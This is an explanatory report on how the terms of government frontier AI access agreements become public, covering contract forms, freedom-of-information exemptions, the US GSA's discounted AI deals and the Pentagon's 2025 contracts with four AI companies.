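# Public disclosure of terms in government frontier AI access agreements, 2024–2026

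## What government AI access agreements contain and how their terms become public

A government AI access agreement is a contract, memorandum or state-to-state arrangement that lets a government, or the people it serves, use a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models usually keep them on their own computers or a cloud provider's, and customers send requests over a network. Customers have access only as long as the supplier and the government that regulates the supplier allow it. Since 2024, governments have signed such agreements for office work, schools and military use, and the public has seen only some of them in full.

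### Legal forms

The most familiar form is the purchase contract, in which the government agrees to pay, the supplier agrees to deliver, and either can seek a legal remedy if the other fails. The terms are rarely all in one document. A signed contract may incorporate the supplier's standard terms, a price schedule and a data protection annex, and later amendments can change any of them, so someone who has read only the original may not know the current terms.

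A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of shared intent that is usually not legally binding. For example, a company might offer to explore uses of its models in public services, and a ministry might offer to help the company find sites for data centres, with neither liable to the other if the plans fail. An MoU can still contain a binding clause, such as one on confidentiality, so its legal effect depends on its wording rather than its title.

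In a state-to-state arrangement, one government agrees to let or help another obtain AI chips, data centres or models. The arrangement can be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The company that runs the model is usually not a party, so a commercial contract, and sometimes an export licence, is also needed before anyone can use what was promised. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes the strongest cyber capability available to Europeans as one that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke.

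### The four terms

Price, data handling, exclusivity and termination are the provisions that matter most to a government that plans to rely on a model. The sample clauses below are invented but typical.

Price terms set what the government pays and what it gets for the money. One might read, "The ministry shall pay £15 per user per month for up to 10,000 users." Published figures often give only the contract ceiling, which is the most the government can pay, and actual spending may be far lower. When the US Department of Defense announced contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025, Dawn reported their value as up to $200 million each.

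Data handling terms set where users' data is stored, who can see it and whether it may be used to train models. For example, a clause might read, "The supplier shall store all prompts and answers within the country, delete them after 30 days and not use them for training." These requirements are separate, so a ban on training does not stop the supplier's staff from reading prompts to look for misuse.

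Exclusivity terms bind a government to one supplier or a supplier to one customer: "The recipient shall run the service only on the supplier's cloud." *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies that condition and restrictions on developing competing models as threats to a country's ability to build its own technology.

Termination terms set how long access lasts, who may end or suspend it, on what grounds and with how much notice. For example: "Either party may end this agreement on 90 days' written notice; the supplier may suspend access at once if its government so orders." Here the notice period offers little protection if the supplier's government orders a suspension, which is the situation a foreign government would worry about.

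### Access in exchange for forgoing development

These clauses also matter to a proposal in the literature on AI benefit-sharing, which covers how countries without leading AI companies might gain from the technology. Under the proposal, states that agreed not to develop frontier AI would be guaranteed access to it. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons renounced them and expected help with civilian nuclear technology in return. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. He lists subsidised access to deployed models and computing capacity reserved for running them as possible compensation. The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence,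 would offer members supervised computing power and safe applications. Dennis and colleagues explain that a lagging state might accept because it could gain more from cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than from entering a risky race, provided that it found the promise credible.

A promise of AI access is hard to make credible. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that a supplier that offers a model over a network, without handing over the model itself, can cut off access at any time. O'Keefe has a reason to want something like this, since a recipient that held the chips and the model could break the agreement and keep both. But the arrangement puts the recipient at risk, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that had planned around promised benefits could be more vulnerable after their withdrawal than before. Stafford and Trager (2022), in a preliminary game-theory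 paper called *The IAEA Solution*, find that a leader cannot buy off a laggard with continuing payments, because the laggard foresees that a leader far enough ahead would have no reason to go on paying. Sharing discoveries can work in their model, because the laggard can still credibly threaten to rejoin the race. Remote access to a model looks more like the payments than the discoveries, so a treaty would need strong wording to make up for weak incentives. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most nations will reject any binding regime on extreme AI risks that lacks an access commitment, and adds that many in the Global South consider the nuclear promise under-delivered. Existing access agreements are an obvious place to look for better wording, if outsiders can read them.

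### How terms become public

Official publication is the best route. If a government posts the signed contract, anyone can check the wording, subject to missing annexes and later amendments. More often, a government publishes an announcement or an entry in a procurement register, the public database of what it buys. A register entry can establish the supplier, dates and value, but it seldom covers data handling or the grounds for suspension. The Pentagon's July 2025 announcement gave a spending ceiling and a purpose, the development of AI "workflows" for national security, but revealed little about the other three terms.

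Companies also describe their own deals. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company's new Pentagon agreement reflected its principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Such a statement is good evidence of what the company wants the public to believe it agreed to, but it cannot show how the contract defines "surveillance" or what exceptions it contains.

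Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws let the public request government records and sue if an agency refuses. The Intercept (2026), an American news site, used such a lawsuit to obtain more than 400 pages on the military's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including later amendments. Many pages were heavily redacted. The records showed that the Department of Defense had asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would refuse military requests as rarely as possible. Neither party had any obvious reason to disclose this voluntarily. The request alone does not establish whether OpenAI provided such a version. Some releases reveal almost nothing. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes records of a payment of more than $100,000 to a generative AI company, in which the Air Force Research Laboratory had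 blacked out page after page entirely.

Members of a parliament can put questions to ministers. The answers are more reliable than a press release because they go on the record and a minister who misleads parliament risks a political penalty. But they are short and address only the question asked, and a minister can decline to answer by citing commercial confidentiality.

Lawsuits between a supplier and a government, or between rival suppliers, can make contract clauses and sworn descriptions of negotiations public. This material is rarely of doubtful authenticity, but its coverage is narrow because lawyers file what bears on the dispute and ask the judge to seal the rest. A leaked document may include a clause that both parties wanted to hide, but readers often cannot tell whether it is the complete, final version.

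### The legal grounds for withholding

Of the nine exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), Exemption 4 matters most for commercial AI contracts. It covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or "confidential". Congress did not define "confidential".

For 45 years courts relied mainly on a test from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). Under that test, information that the government required a company to provide was confidential only if disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or substantially harm the company's competitive position. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington made an exception for information that companies supplied voluntarily, which was confidential if the company did not customarily disclose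 it.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ended the harm test. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the food-stamp programme redeemed every year. The department released store names and addresses but withheld the amounts. The district court ordered their release, finding that disclosure could do retailers some competitive harm but not "substantial" harm. The department chose not to appeal, but a grocers' trade association intervened, appealed and won in the Supreme Court. The majority read "confidential" in its ordinary sense of private or secret. It held that information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The justices left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

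Logan's legal commentary, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), concluded that the Supreme Court's decision in that case had probably made it substantially easier to treat information as confidential. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had urged the Court to take the case, welcomed the decision for the same reason. Agencies must still examine the circumstances in which they received the information, and a confidentiality label does not prove that a company customarily keeps it private. The journalist Miranda Spivack therefore overstates the ruling in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* (2026) by writing that a company can now compel the government to keep information secret simply by labeling it confidential.

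The Department of Justice's October 2019 guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, tells agencies to consider both conditions and to ask the company for its views where necessary. An assurance may be express or implied, and a history of protecting similar records can imply one. If an agency gave notice that it would publish the information, the company cannot later call it confidential. The guidance adds that the price the government pays for goods or services reflects the government's own actions, so a supplier will often struggle to show that it reasonably expected the price to stay secret. Other terms may also be open to disclosure, since Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person" and a clause that two parties negotiated does not clearly fit that description. Congress amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies must generally foresee harm to a protected interest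 before they withhold a record, and requesters have used this to bring arguments about harm back into Exemption 4 cases.

Military and intelligence agreements face a different obstacle to disclosure, Exemption 1, which protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. It applies regardless of the supplier's commercial practices, and judges tend to defer to the government on what it covers.

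Exemption 5 covers internal government deliberation, such as drafts and advice that officials exchange before a decision. It should not normally apply to an executed contract, which records a decision and has already gone to an outside company. It can still apply to internal records about the contract, so an agency might release a termination clause but withhold the memo in which an official warned against accepting it.

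British law also protects commercial interests but adds a public interest test. Section 43 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and information whose disclosure would prejudice someone's commercial interests. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that both exemptions are qualified, so an authority may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The ICO lists accountability, the best use of public resources and fair commercial competition among the interests that can favour disclosure.

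The authority also needs evidence from the supplier. In a 2008 summary of the regulator's guidance, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that an authority should not speculate about harm on behalf of a company that has raised no concern. The firm added that a contract does not usually count as information obtained from a third party, which makes a separate exemption for material that outsiders supply in confidence harder to use for contracts.

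The British requester has the better position on paper, but the process can be slow even for routine contracts. In October 2024 a member of the public asked a London council for a deed that changed its agreement with a leisure-centre operator. The council refused under section 43, the regulator ordered disclosure, and the council appealed, which led to the 2026 tribunal case *London Borough of Hillingdon v The Information Commissioner*.

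### The case for confidentiality and the objections

Suppliers say rivals would exploit their terms if they were published. Witnesses in the Argus Leader trial said a competitor could use real sales figures to estimate a store's turnover, choose sites to undercut it and plan marketing. An AI company could similarly argue against disclosing discounts, since every other customer would ask for the lowest published price. Governments also favour confidentiality because companies share more when they expect it. In Argus Leader, the Supreme Court presumed that the Agriculture Department had promised retailers privacy to induce them to join the food-stamp programme and supply useful data. For military systems, officials add that details of safeguards and deployment could help an adversary.

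The commercial argument for secrecy seems stronger for price than for the other terms, because a rival gains little from learning that a ministry can leave on 90 days' notice or that its data stays in the country. Yet American guidance treats price as the hardest term to keep secret.

Critics object that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a supplier has kept its word. Spivack cites New Flyer, a bus manufacturer with a contract of about $500 million from the Los Angeles transit authority, which had promised more than 50 full-time jobs at $11 to nearly $50 an hour. When a labour group asked for the records, the authority planned to release them, and the company sued to stop it, citing trade secrets. After more than 18 months in court, the group obtained many of the documents and found that many workers had earned no more than $17 an hour early in the contract. The group filed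 a fraud complaint, which New Flyer settled for $7 million without admitting wrongdoing. The case concerns buses and a state law, but it illustrates why outsiders can put little trust in a promise in a public contract when they can see neither the promise nor the evidence of performance.

A second complaint is about overuse. In Britain, the Online Journalism Blog's *What to do if your FOI is refused under ‘commercial sensitivity’* warns that authorities often misuse commercial sensitivity as a catch-all reason to refuse requests. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part in *Argus Leader*, thought it self-defeating to withhold information because a company habitually keeps it secret, since FOIA exists to give people information they cannot get elsewhere.

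### Disclosure status

Each of the four terms in an agreement has a disclosure status, a label for how the public knows about that term. The statuses can differ within one agreement. For example, the price may be in an official register, while only a newspaper has described the termination clause.

| Disclosure status | Source of the knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official text | A party published the agreement itself | Annexes or amendments may be missing |
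| Party's summary | An announcement, register entry, ministerial answer or company post | The party chose what to include |
| Freedom-of-information release | A government released records on request or after a lawsuit | Redactions; drafts among final documents |
| Court record | A party filed the text or a sworn description in litigation | Covers mainly the points in dispute |
| Press report | Journalists described documents or conversations that remain private | Readers cannot check the original |
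| Not found in public | Searches turned up no source for the term | Supports no conclusion about the agreement |

A term that cannot be found in public may still exist in an unpublished annex, a classified amendment or a document that nobody has yet requested. It may also be absent from the agreement, as a price often is from a memorandum under which nobody buys anything. An official refusal does not always settle whether the term exists. Older British guidance, the *Freedom of Information Act Awareness Guidance No 5*, lets an authority decline to confirm that it holds commercial information, other than a trade secret, where confirmation would prejudice commercial interests. US agencies sometimes give the same answer about classified programmes. A redacted passage under the heading "Termination" is more informative than such a refusal, because it shows that the parties wrote something there.

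## The US civilian discount deals and their published prices

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the US federal government, began announcing deals that gave other agencies frontier AI models for about a dollar. The deals are part of OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. Suppliers have more commercial reason to hide the price than any other term, but GSA put it in the headline. A year later the best-known offers were expiring, and agencies had to work out how much it would cost to keep using the models.

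### How a OneGov deal works

GSA negotiates one offer with a supplier and makes it available mainly through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies can order without starting a new procurement. GSA had arranged OneGov discounts with Oracle, Adobe, Salesforce and others before it turned to AI, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported in August 2025. GSA added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the schedule one day before it announced the first AI price.

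The offer does not commit any agency to buy anything. Under the current OpenAI deal, each agency places and funds its own order, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*. Agencies can buy through a reseller such as Carahsoft, which published a purchase guide for the 2025 ChatGPT offer. An agency's terms may therefore be spread across GSA's agreement with the supplier, a schedule contract, the agency's own order and the supplier's standard terms. GSA's announcements summarise the offer but do not reproduce any of these documents.

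### The near-free offers of 2025

On 6 August 2025, GSA announced that each participating federal agency could pay $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. OpenAI would also provide training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. GSA did not say in the announcement where OpenAI would store agencies' data or whether the company could train on it.

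Six days later GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude for $1 per agency for up to a year. The offer also covered Congress and the courts, pending their approval. It included new models as Anthropic released them and Claude for Government, a version with federal security authorisation for sensitive unclassified work.

Google and xAI charged roughly $0.42 to $0.47 a year, and Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for a year, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that Google's price was $0.47 per agency, with an expiry date of 15 November 2026.

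Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, and Wilkinson both describe the Anthropic offer as $1 per user, but GSA announced it as $1 per agency. An agency with 5,000 users would pay $5,000 under the first price and $1 under the second. GSA negotiated the deal, so its announcement is the better evidence for the 2025 price.

Carahsoft's guide to the ChatGPT offer provides some of the missing terms. It lists US-only data residency, meaning that agencies' data stays on computers in the United States, and attributes this to OpenAI's agreement with GSA. It also gives a contract period of 14 August 2025 to 30 September 2026, with the same end date for every customer. An agency that joined in June 2026 would have had about four months at the promotional price rather than the year GSA advertised. Subscriptions would not renew automatically. There would be no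 "true-up", the later charge that software companies often make when a customer has added users, so an agency could enrol its entire staff for $1.

But the $1 price covered only the core product. The guide lists credits for continued use of advanced features as an add-on, and defines "unlimited" use in the first 60 days as 100 million units. Support packages also cost extra, in tiers based on the number of users. Carahsoft gave none of these prices and told buyers to ask for a quote. So the public knows the entry price for the first year but cannot tell from it what a heavy user paid.

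### The 2026 replacements

On 10 September 2026, 20 days before the first offer expired, GSA announced its replacement. From 1 October, OpenAI would charge agencies by usage, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Agencies would get 50% off, with no platform fee and no minimum order. The offer would last 27 months and also be open to state, local and tribal governments. They could buy from OpenAI, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces.

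OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) confirms the dates, 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, and adds the list price of the waived fee. It also states that ChatGPT Enterprise does not use business data, including inputs and outputs, to train or improve OpenAI's models. This statement describes the product, and OpenAI says customers will keep the protections of the services they choose, so an agency ordering a different service would have to check which protections apply. Neither announcement repeats the US-only residency in Carahsoft's guide. OpenAI's offer page also limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage", which could matter to an agency buying through a cloud provider. GSA's announcement does not include this limit.

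A website update in September extended Anthropic's $1 offer from 30 September to 31 October. The new terms came on 27 October, four days before the offer expired. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40% discount on the company's enterprise and government products and on its API, through which other software uses the model. There is no minimum spend for agencies. State, local, tribal and territorial governments are eligible, and the discount is due to extend to purchases through cloud providers in the following months. The announcement gives no end date.

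### What 5,000 users would cost

An agency with 5,000 ChatGPT users paid $1 for the core product in the first year, or a fiftieth of a cent per user. For the second year, the deal charges it no licence fee, and because there is no minimum order, the agency would pay nothing at all if its staff stopped using the service. The old fee was $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's announcement and *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), though OpenAI's offer page gives it as "$15/month" without specifying that it is per user. At that list price, the agency would owe 5,000 × $15 × 12, or $900,000 a year, and $2,025,000 over the full 27 months.

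The usage bill is another matter. For each model the agency uses, it pays half the list price per token (p) times the number of tokens (q):

bill = 0.5 × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

The announcements specify only the 50 percent discount. They don't give a price per token or commit OpenAI to keeping its list prices unchanged until 2029. GSA calls the pricing "stable", but only the percentage is fixed, so the price agencies pay could change whenever OpenAI changes its list prices. Even with a complete price list, an agency would have to guess how much its staff will use to predict its spending.

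The agency's bill depends heavily on that guess, as some invented figures show. Suppose each of the 5,000 users uses $5 of tokens a month at list prices, enough for some drafting and summarising. The list-price total is $300,000 a year, and the agency pays $150,000. Now suppose 500 of them are programmers who run AI agents all day and use $500 each a month, while the other 4,500 stay at $5. The list-price total rises to $3.27 million and the agency pays $1.635 million, nearly 11 times as much for the same number of users at the same discount. The programmers account for about 92% of the bill.

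Wilkinson cites two analyst warnings about this pattern. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester says a small group of power users can account for a disproportionate share of costs, and the firm Gartner finds usage-based costs hard to predict because vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens. OpenAI offers agencies usage estimates and spending controls. A spending cap would make the bill predictable, but an agency that ran out of money in August would have to find more or go without until the next budget.

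Records from the first year would help only partly with the estimate. Nobody had a reason to economise under a flat price with no true-up, and staff may behave differently once each request costs money. The agency also needs to know the cost of leaving, which published prices don't include. That cost depends on how many procedures it has built around ChatGPT and how easily it could move them to another supplier.

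### GSA's AI terms and conditions

GSA's September announcement says the OpenAI agreement incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions" to help safeguard government data. It does not identify the version, and there were several in 2026.

GSA released the first draft of a standard AI clause for its schedule contracts on 6 March, then postponed adding it and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft came soon after what the law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Industry objected strongly. In June GSA sought comments on a second draft, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes as substantially revised in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

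The final version appeared at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts at their discretion (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to add it to the schedule's standard terms on 6 November. The OpenAI deal came more than two weeks before the final clause. GSA may have used the June draft, negotiated separate wording or planned to insert the final text later, but its announcement does not show which.

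The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covers data in far more detail than any company's announcement. The government would own everything its staff typed into a model and everything the model produced. The supplier could use this material only to perform the contract, to provide support, or for purposes the contracting officer had approved in writing. The draft expressly bars using it to train or improve any AI model, or for marketing or business decisions. The supplier's staff could look at it only where strictly necessary, and each access would be logged in a record the government could see. At the end of the contract, the supplier would have to delete all copies and certify in writing that it had done so.

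The June draft kept government ownership and the ban on training, according to a summary by PubKGroup, a procurement news service. Will's news story about the changes in the final clause doesn't mention either being weakened, but it is less reliable evidence than the clause itself. GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The final clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A log showing that one office had suddenly tripled its questions about a particular country might qualify even if it didn't include the questions.

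The March draft tries to keep agencies free to switch suppliers. Suppliers would have to use open formats, avoid creating "vendor dependencies" and let agencies export their conversations, files and knowledge bases in a form other systems could read. However, the draft would restrict the government's choice by allowing contractors to use only American AI systems. If a supplier customised a model for an agency, that version would be for the government's exclusive use.

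The standard clause's termination provisions are the most interesting for a state that wants assured access. The March draft gives the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, and the system could not refuse requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. Before withdrawing a major model version, the supplier would have to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with the old and new versions side by side. This comes closer to an access guarantee than anything in the price announcements, but the licence lasts only as long as the contract. Another paragraph lets the parties to an individual order agree to revise the sections on data, licensing, portability and model changes, so readers cannot be sure that a particular agency received the standard clause unaltered.

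The government's power to suspend use of a system grew as the clause developed. The March version allowed suspension until the supplier had fixed performance problems. The final version, Will reports, allows it at any time. Suppliers also won concessions. The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, and the final clause caps a supplier's liability for the cost of removing its system after such a termination at 25% of the affected order. On a $1 order, the agency could recover at most 25 cents of that cost, however much it had spent building its work around the model.

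The final clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service wherever it applies, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An agency with the clause in its contract would therefore have firmer data protections than OpenAI's product page describes.

### Savings and dependence

GSA argues that the near-free offers saved money and sped up adoption. It credits OneGov AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. That is a sensible reason for a cheap trial, since an agency learns much more about its needs from using a model for a year than from sales presentations.

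The savings figure, which works out at $400 per employee, is hard to assess because GSA's announcement does not explain the baseline. If GSA compared the $1 price with list prices, the total includes licences that agencies would never have bought at full price. Savings estimates based on percentage discounts can also mislead, because they rise with spending. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, governments would have to use $2.5 billion of Claude at list prices and pay $1.5 billion for it.

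Evidence of adoption is stronger, although it comes from the companies. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT under existing agreements. It also says Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. Anthropic reports that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. These may be real gains for the public, but an office that has reorganised its work around a 15-minute process would find it hard to go back to two weeks. Under usage-based pricing, a twentyfold increase in tokens would also raise the bill twentyfold unless prices fall.

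Critics of introductory pricing worry that a supplier can afford to give its product away if customers will find it hard to leave when the price rises. Wilkinson says agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing" as the first deals neared their end. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were all originally due to expire on 30 September 2026, so an agency could not count on switching among the three to keep a near-free service. A GSA official had previewed extensions and new deals some weeks earlier, but federal budgets take far longer than that to change.

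Defenders can reply that the feared price squeeze has been mild so far. Agencies have several suppliers, none of the new offers from OpenAI and Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, and both companies still charge well below their list prices. Competition seems to limit how far a single supplier can raise its price above its rivals', but it helps an agency less when all the suppliers move from flat fees to metered usage, as OpenAI and Anthropic did within two months of each other. The export rules in GSA's clause would make it easier for an agency to move its files to another supplier, but its employees would still have to change their habits.

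### California's deals

California obtained similar discounts in 2026. In June it agreed with Anthropic on half-price Claude for all state agencies, even though the federal government had labelled the company a security risk (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). On 4 December OpenAI announced a statewide agreement, open to local as well as state agencies, with no monthly fee per user, 50% off usage and no minimum commitment. The announcement came weeks after California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack by its test AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*).

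Both governments' discounts are public, so a federal buyer can see that California got 50% off Claude in June and that GSA got 40% in October. The comparison is rough because the products and list prices may differ. Here too, the published discount does not give a final price, and OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* directs agencies to request a quote.

### Disclosure status of the four terms

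The announcements and GSA's standard clause together cover many terms, but they are separate documents, and the public cannot assume that every order includes both the announced terms and the clause. The signed agreements and orders, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act, would show whether each order does.

| Term | Disclosure status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Party's summary: GSA and the companies announced the $1 fees and later discounts | Add-on prices, future list prices and what each agency spends |
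| Data handling | Official text for GSA's standard clause; party's summary for OpenAI's training policy and Carahsoft's US-only residency | Which version of the clause is in each deal, and whether an order changes it |
| Exclusivity | Party's summary, by implication: GSA deals with several suppliers and agencies have no minimum purchase; official text for the draft rules on portability | Whether any signed agreement contains further restrictions |
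| Termination | Party's summary for OpenAI's end date, with none announced for Anthropic's new deal; official text for the government's right to suspend | Whether and on what notice a supplier may suspend or end access |

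## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies

On 14 July 2025, three weeks before the first $1 deal for civilian agencies, the US Department of Defense announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The department published little about these contracts beyond the spending ceiling, whereas the civilian deals had public prices and partly public rules on data. More details emerged in 2026, after a news site sued to obtain the contracts and Anthropic sued the department over how it had ended their relationship. The court papers refer to the department as the Department of War, the name it has used since September 2025.

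### The July 2025 awards

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) described the work only as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The companies disclosed little more. Kelly's *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (2025) repeated the $200 million ceiling for Google, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) relayed the same figure from xAI. Anthropic disclosed that its award was a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement".

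An other transaction agreement is a contract outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. The Pentagon often uses such agreements to commission prototypes. The parties can negotiate their own terms, so an outsider cannot assume that an agreement includes the publicly available standard clauses of an ordinary federal contract, such as the government's right to terminate for its own convenience. The agreements are also hard to trace. The newsletter writer Jack Poulson explains that they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending, and that the Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to the procurement database that did list them.

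The best official source on the contracts' funding is the Pentagon's daily list of large awards, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). It gives each agreement a value of $200 million but an initial obligation (money legally committed) of only $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling. The agreements are for a "fixed amount", so the government pays agreed sums rather than reimbursing costs. The list covers three of the four awards, to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. The notice for OpenAI, with the same figures, had come out in June. By elimination, AIQ Phase must hold the xAI award, but the name "xAI" does not appear on the list.

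Later records suggest that spending under the agreements stayed low. *HQ08832590012*, the entry for the OpenAI agreement in the commercial database HigherGov, shows about $2.0 million obligated by the end of March 2026. An amendment had moved the potential end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists an end date of 14 July 2027 for Anthropic's agreement, a year later than the Pentagon's notice had estimated. *HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590015*, also from HigherGov, list $1,999,998 each over two years for Google and AIQ Phase. According to these records, the department had committed about $8 million out of a possible $800 million. The true figure may be higher, because the Anthropic entry dates from August 2025 and the department may have paid the companies through other contracts.

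### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

The Intercept requested the contracts and sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It told the Pentagon to leave out drafts and asked only for final, executed documents, which the exemption for internal deliberation should not normally cover.

The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, which The Intercept reported on in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* and *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The government redacted the descriptions of work added in later versions of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A court would be more likely to question the confidentiality claims than the secrecy claims, but the articles do not break the redactions down by ground, so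 it is unclear how many a court might reverse.

The release includes one OpenAI contract for classified networks, but the government still owes The Intercept the equivalents from the other companies. The Pentagon now describes a released OpenAI document with disputed wording on "minimal refusal rates" as a draft, and The Intercept is waiting for the final version. None of the released documents is marked as a draft, so readers cannot assume that every page was in force, even though the request excluded drafts.

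The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. But its account of the July 2025 contracts relies heavily on direct quotes, and the objections it reports from OpenAI and the Pentagon concern the disputed draft.

### What the companies agreed to do

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from logistics and intelligence to combat. Under the contracts, the companies supply their best language models and advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. The Pentagon may in turn give them test datasets for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.

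The companies also promised briefings on how their models perform, likely future applications and how they expect the technology to develop. Such briefings could be nearly as valuable as the models to a government that depends on a few suppliers, because it would learn about upcoming technology before deciding what to buy. Google took on additional duties, including briefing the department on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" in both classified and unclassified settings, and leading seminars on responsible use of AI.

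Engineers and policy staff from each company would take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants decide how to respond to a simulated crisis. The companies would also forecast risks from their next models to help the department avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products, and that such forecasts have so far offered little evidence. She would rely on independent assessment. Her objection is strong, but a developer's staff may be the only people who have worked with an unreleased model, so the department would probably need both their forecasts and an independent check on them.

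Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, says the contracts cast doubt on the limits AI companies claim to place on military use. She points out that all four contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems", among other areas, and Anthropic later refused to allow its model in lethal autonomous warfare. The two positions are compatible because many autonomous systems carry no weapons, but the quoted text does not define "autonomous systems".

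Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, the products or services a company must provide. Their descriptions are blacked out, so the public can see that the project grew but not what the Pentagon added.

### The four terms in the released pages

The Intercept's articles add little pricing information to the official notices. They give the ceiling and the two-year duration but no payment schedule or price per user or token.

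The quoted data provisions cover what the department may share with the companies. They do not establish whether a company may train its commercial models on that data, how long it may keep the data, or who owns the results. The contracts provide for "iterative refinement" of models on real military problems. A company would probably want to use that work to improve its other products, so an outsider would want to see the clause that permits or forbids this.

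The department made four parallel awards, so it had not committed to a single supplier. It is less clear whether a company may sell other customers, such as allied governments, a prototype it developed under its contract.

Neither article quotes a termination clause, although the contracts very probably contain one. *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, a blank model agreement of the same legal type from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has termination provisions in its second article and covers patent and data rights in its sixth and seventh. A different office issued the four AI contracts and may have negotiated different wording. Anthropic's dispute with the department is the best available evidence of how one of these relationships could end.

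### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

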